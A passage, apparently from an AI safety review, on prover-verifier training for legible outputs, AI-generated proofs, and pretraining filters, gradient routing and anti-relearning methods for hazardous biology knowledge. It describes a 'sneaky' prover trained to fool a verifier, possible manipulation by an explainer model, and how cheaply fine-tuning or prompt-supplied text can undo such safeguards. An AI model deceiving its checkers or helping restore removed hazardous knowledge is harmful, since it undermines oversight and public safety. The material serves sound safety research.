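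Halpern and Pearl make the idea precise enough for a program to use. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, and an explanation supplies facts that rule some of them out until the cause is clear. Suppose a pump's alarm means either a blocked tube or an empty bag. Telling the nurse that the bag is full leaves only the blocked tube, but adding that the alarm works properly would not help, since that fact rules out neither cause. A restricted model could do this calculation if given the list of situations, but working out the list from a worried or confused person's question would be much harder.

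### Training a model to be easy to check

The opposing view is that users often need to know only that an answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) distinguishes legibility, meaning how easy an answer is to verify, from an explanation of how the model reached it. The paper argues that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

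Researchers first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family solely for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The verifier then trained on both kinds, and the process started again. In the most successful version, the prover's reward depended on *s*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score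 for that batch of solutions:

- reward = *s*, if *s* is above zero and the solution suits the role
- reward = −*s*, if *s* is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- reward = −1, if *s* is zero or below

The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, people could check them as easily as the original model's solutions, and many more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and show its size only on a chart.

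This is encouraging for a restricted model, because the verifier stood in for a human reader during training. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computation worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poor training settings may partly explain these failures.

But both models had already learned from human writing, and the researchers had fine-tuned them on mathematics that included human-written proofs. A prover trained only on computed proofs might develop a style that suits the verifier but confuses people. The contractors' task was also narrow, because someone can confirm every line of a solution without understanding why the method works or when it would fail.

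### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a chess system from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that strong players could learn.

They looked for concepts as directions in the system's internal numbers. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then searched for the simplest direction *v* that satisfied this condition at each step:

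*v* · (internal numbers on the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (internal numbers on the worse line)

The condition can also be reversed, for plans that avoid something. Most of the directions the researchers found were no use for teaching. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could do so from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games seemed to contain those ideas already, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

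Four grandmasters each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The table shows how often each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
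| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

The first three grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the smallest gain was one puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so easier puzzles or familiarity with the test could explain part of the improvement. The researchers did include such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and random positions helped it less than examples of the concept.

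AlphaZero had no model of its readers, but people supplied one. The second filter used human games as a record of what players already knew, and the grandmasters worked out the explanations themselves. One realised that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn advance that later gave White a target to attack. A beginner who saw the same moves would probably have learned very little.

### Proofs that a computer had already checked

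Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof checker can establish that a result is true before any person understands it. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether true or false values for *n* variables can satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed *c* above zero for which every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) time. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

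OpenAI released a refutation with a proof in Lean, the language AlphaProof also uses. Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also has a Lean proof. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

Mathematicians wanted a further explanation of the proof, though Lean could check it without one. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, without trying to match the best speed. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation.

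Simplicity wasn't the only thing missing. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly:

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

Here *C* is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction after *n* equals 1 when *n* is 2^16 and has fallen only to a half when *n* is 2^256. A programmer who knew only that the algorithm beats 2^(*cn*) might expect faster software. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with this bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

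OpenAI's paper doesn't state this limit. The omission doesn't make the proof less correct, but the limit is what a programmer would most want to know, and it was found only because someone thought to ask. Lean also can't check whether the statement it verified expresses the intended result. Szeider confirmed that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

The AI systems behind such results were trained on enormous amounts of human text, but Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. Knowledge of people evidently isn't enough to make a model explain well. Training that rewards only correct answers may be partly responsible, as it was in the experiment with school mathematics.

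### Whether understanding is the goal

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, warns that AI-produced ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them and pass them on. On this view, a restricted model that produced only checked proofs would leave most of the work undone.

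Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the statement but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he writes that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret what AI produces. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry their field's insights in their heads, but he still expects enormous benefits from AI.

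Evidence can't settle what mathematics is for, but Cohn also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on valuing understanding for its own sake. People who lack understanding often can't tell what they need to know, so a non-mathematician probably won't ask the question whose answer would help most. A restricted model would answer the question as asked. Cohn adds that nobody gains deep understanding passively, so even a very good explanation leaves work for the reader.

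### A separate system to explain the answers

A restricted model needs no model of the reader when its answer goes to a proof checker, a laboratory test or another program. It may need very little of one when the readers are experts with time to study the answer, as the grandmasters and complexity theorists were. A model of the reader matters more for ordinary users. For example, a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not think to mention a herbal remedy, and may stop taking both medicines after reading a list of rare side effects. A restricted model might get the chemistry right and still leave out a question about other remedies or fail to put the risks in proportion.

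A second system could explain the result. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training one model, the solver, only for correct answers, and another, the translator, to turn those answers into a form that a weaker model can check. This avoided the legibility tax. In principle, the solver could be a restricted model and the translator a general one, but the experiment was designed to make solutions checkable and did not try to keep knowledge of people out of the solver.

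The translator would bring back the risk of manipulation that removing text about people was meant to reduce, because it would contain knowledge about people and users would read its output instead of the solver's. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the contractors found the sneaky prover's wrong solutions harder to spot as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

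A translator could also mislead people without any hidden aim. Tim Miller describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms. Some preferred a single disease even when the information they were given made a combination of diseases more likely. A translator rewarded for satisfying its users could learn to give the simpler explanation instead of the likelier one. Miller also suggests that simpler explanations may build more trust.

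The danger is smallest where something else checks the answer. A translator could misdescribe what a theorem means, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false proof. The patient has no comparable check, though a pharmacist could compare the translator's advice with the solver's original answer, and the developer could limit the translator to claims that the answer supports. But that limit would also stop the translator from raising the herbal remedy, unless someone had asked the solver about it. The translator would need to know both pharmacology and people to ask the patient the right questions, and a second model would need the same knowledge to check answers for harm.

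## Whether lost abilities can be restored without restoring the hazard

If a filter has weakened a model's knowledge of immunology, the developer could train the finished model on immunology papers that contain nothing dangerous. If this worked, the loss of benign abilities would matter much less. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it too. If a small amount of text can restore the model's immunology, a similarly small amount may supply the dangerous knowledge the filter was supposed to keep out.

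A developer can restore a harmless ability without restoring the hazard if the hazardous ability takes much more training to restore than the harmless one, or if only trusted people have the means to restore it. Most relearning experiments measure how hard it is to regain hazardous knowledge and provide much less evidence about harmless knowledge.

### Fine-tuning a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on expert-selected papers from the field that the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had learned some of the material but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner. Circuit breaking, for example, lost its effect after a small amount of the same kind of training. Rathi and Radford also found that the effects of filtering last longer than those of attempts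 to remove knowledge from a finished model.

Even harmless fine-tuning can disable a safeguard by accident, so O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. So general training doesn't restore the missing knowledge, though training on immunology papers, which are much closer to the filter's target, might restore it.

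The researchers claim only "tamper-resistance", because they expect that enough good data would defeat any filter. They concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

Data may be the larger obstacle for an attacker. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous data, cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think a truly hazardous collection could be harder to assemble. A developer who wants to restore a model's knowledge of immunology has an advantage over the attacker, because ordinary immunology papers are plentiful and need little expert selection. The advantage is smaller where the filter has removed published research, because an attacker would only have to identify it.

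Suitable data are easier to find in public protein databases, and the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained on filtered data regained its lost ability for at most about $80 of computing. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viruses that its developers had excluded. The model then predicted unfamiliar viral sequences better. On one task relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5.

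They conclude that fine-tuning can restore such abilities "to some degree", but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much. So a laboratory that fine-tuned the model for vaccine research couldn't tell whether it had recovered most of the lost ability or very little.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so they could still understand and use the information that the filter had removed.

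This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because anyone can connect the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That is true of a single abstract, but less reassuring if the model can find and compare hundreds of papers by itself. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

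The same result is useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep a library of dual-use material and connect it only to the accounts of trusted users. The same model, without retraining, would then give a vaccine laboratory answers that the public could not get. The provider could also withdraw access at any time.

A library might also repair some of the collateral loss. The provider could check a collection of ordinary immunology papers for hazardous material, then connect every user to it. The provider would not need to vet anyone or change the model's parameters.

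It is less clear how much expertise a library can restore, because each question in the experiment came with the abstract that contained its answer. A researcher who asks why a vaccine protected young animals but not old ones may need facts from a dozen papers and may not know which ones. A model trained without immunology might search for the wrong terms or fail to notice that one paper contradicts the others. These limits would also hinder an attacker, so the experiment probably overstates both the hazard and the benefit of a library for work that goes beyond looking things up.

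### Keeping the knowledge in removable parameters

GRAM, the method with removable modules described earlier, lets a developer give vetted users a full model and everyone else a limited one. The developer can restore the removed knowledge instantly, but the public can't, because the parameters that hold it stay on the developer's servers.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique behind GRAM. In ordinary training, a program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask, *m*, to this step. In its simplest form:

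change in a parameter = −(step size) × *m* × (slope of the loss)

For a virology passage, *m* is 1 for the parameters set aside for virology and 0 for the rest.

Cloud and colleagues tried a version of this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, marking only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the set-aside region raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model on a little ordinary text to repair it, and on a little hazardous text to test whether the removal would last. After both steps, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on the hazardous papers and 0.032 above it on web text. The model's typical probability for the next token was therefore about 17% lower on the hazardous papers and 3% lower on web text.

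So the general damage was almost entirely repairable, but most of the damage to hazardous biology disappeared too. The final figures were measured after both kinds of training, so they don't show how much hazardous knowledge the harmless repair alone restored. Cloud and colleagues also found that a smaller model got worse at everything else as they routed more text. They accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing may achieve a better trade-off than filtering.

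Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured its effect on neighbouring subjects. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. For comparison, they trained some models with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and others with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

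Even the weak filter made the model worse at predicting articles on those three neighbouring subjects, although it removed none of those articles. Some of what a model knows about medicine evidently comes from biology articles. Routing harmed predictions on these subjects more than the weak filter did and less than the strict one, but it removed more biology knowledge than either. Routing also slowed learning in general. The routed model predicted articles on culture, geography and history only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

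The routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain biology, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million the weakly filtered model needed. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone unlearning, a treatment meant to erase it, needed only 13 million. The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring the subject to this small model by fine-tuning still took two thirds as much text as the filter had withheld.

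Routing also copes better with hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise in biology, they tend to absorb most of what the model learns from unmarked biology passages as well. Shilov and colleagues measured what escapes as follows:

leakage = target text that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unmarked target text in the corpus

A test of routing used children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazard. In one model, the remaining parameters learned only as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With a filter, leakage is 100%, because a document that the filter misses trains the whole model. A developer who uses routing might therefore be able to label only the clearest cases as hazardous and leave borderline immunology papers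 unlabeled. However, the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters, and two languages are much easier to separate than two branches of biology.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects at once. GRAM's four removable modules can produce 16 combinations of abilities from one training run. To match five of these by filtering, a developer would have to train five models, at five times the cost. The researchers score each model by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep and 0.94 on the general collection, while filtering scored 0.96 on both.

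On realistic data, only half of which was labeled, GRAM did much better than filtering, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Switching a module back on restored performance on its subject to the normal level without changing general performance.

For vetted users, this largely resolves the dilemma. It helps everyone else less, because they get the limited model, which GRAM aims to make resemble a filtered one. If filtering out virology data weakens a model's grasp of immunology, deleting the virology module probably will too. The general score is too broad an average to rule out such a loss.

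Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing text in the public model's prompt. No one knows whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation between modules. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to models of 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

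### Training against relearning

An open-weight developer can't rely on withheld parameters to stop relearning, so the limited model itself has to be hard to retrain. *DETER* tests whether extra training can make retraining harder. The method filters medical documents out of the pretraining data. At regular intervals during pretraining, it also adds a training step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

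The table compares this with other methods on models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
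| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took 20 times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone, but DETER also moderately weakened the model's ability in biology. The model typically gave each token of a correct biology answer about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. For each point by which DETER raised the loss in medicine, it raised the loss in biology by 0.14 points, compared with 0.35 for the document filter.

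The spillover into biology was worse in smaller models. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised the biology loss by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering alone. The improvement with size is encouraging, but it may be partly because the largest model received a weaker treatment.

Recovery from DETER still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining text, and every method tested eventually failed. Some of this rapid recovery is probably superficial. The models had learned from educational web pages, so a little training on medical papers would teach them how such papers are written as well as what they contain. That may be one reason the filtered model in this study recovered after 0.10 million tokens, while the larger models of O'Brien and colleagues still had gaps in their knowledge after 300 million.

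In one of the paper's side experiments, applying the reversed steps only to medical words, instead of whole documents, generally reduced the spillover into biology but also made medicine easier to relearn. At 113 million parameters, relearning took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much text as with filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times when the steps covered whole documents. The difference is small, and mistakes in labelling the words could account for it.

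However, a method can damage a model's benign abilities without suppressing the targeted ones for long. Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to smooth out the next ones. When ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when each had its own. The shared record also seemed to suppress medicine far more strongly, but almost all of that extra effect vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

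### Restoring only the harmless ability

None of these studies reports the experiment that would test the dilemma directly. Researchers would take a filtered model, train it on harmless text from the neighbouring field, and measure how much of each ability came back:

share restored = (score after repair − score before) ÷ (unfiltered score − score before)

Suppose a filter lowers a model's immunology score from 50% to 40% and its hazardous biology score from 43% to 34%. If repair then raises immunology to 48% and hazardous biology to 35%, it has restored 80% of the points lost in immunology and 11% of those lost in hazardous biology. The developer could undo most of the side effect and keep most of the protection. If repair restored about 80% of both losses, the two abilities would be too entangled for this kind of repair.

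The closest existing evidence comes from two models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with the same strict blocklist in the main stage. In the final stage, they kept the blocklist for one model and switched to the classifier for the other, which let harmless science back in. The switch raised the MMLU score from 43.2% to 44.8%, close to the unfiltered model's 44.9%. It raised the average of the two WMDP biology scores only from 29.9% to 30.4%, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model. By the formula above, the switch restored 94% of the lost general ability and 5% of the lost hazardous knowledge.

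These shares are uncertain, although they look very favourable. The 1.6-point difference on MMLU could be due to chance, and MMLU covers far more than the neighbouring fields. The multiple-choice WMDP score fell, but the WMDP score without answer options rose by 2.3 points, a fifth of what the filter had removed. In a second pair of models, both filtered with the classifier in the main stage, the milder final stage similarly raised MMLU by 0.7 points and lowered average hazardous knowledge by 0.5. In both pairs, the change came during pretraining, so neither comparison shows what would happen if a developer tried to repair a finished model.

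O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents full of false claims about hazardous biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. They suspect that any text that sounds biological helps a model exploit shortcuts in the questions. Harmless immunology papers could have the same effect, so a higher WMDP score after repair wouldn't prove that dangerous knowledge had returned.

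A good experiment would therefore use questions without answer options and give the unfiltered model the same extra training. It would also train another copy of the filtered model on an equal amount of unrelated text, to separate the effect of the immunology training from that of any further training.

Testing the repaired model once would not be enough, because its score on hazardous biology could stay low even if the repair had made that knowledge easier to learn. A model that has relearned immunology has most of the vocabulary and background that specialised papers assume. Researchers would have to compare how much hostile fine-tuning the repaired and unrepaired models need before they learn the hazardous knowledge, and how well each uses a passage supplied in its prompt. If the repaired model needed only a tenth as much training, the repair would have removed most of the filter's protection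 while restoring the harmless ability.
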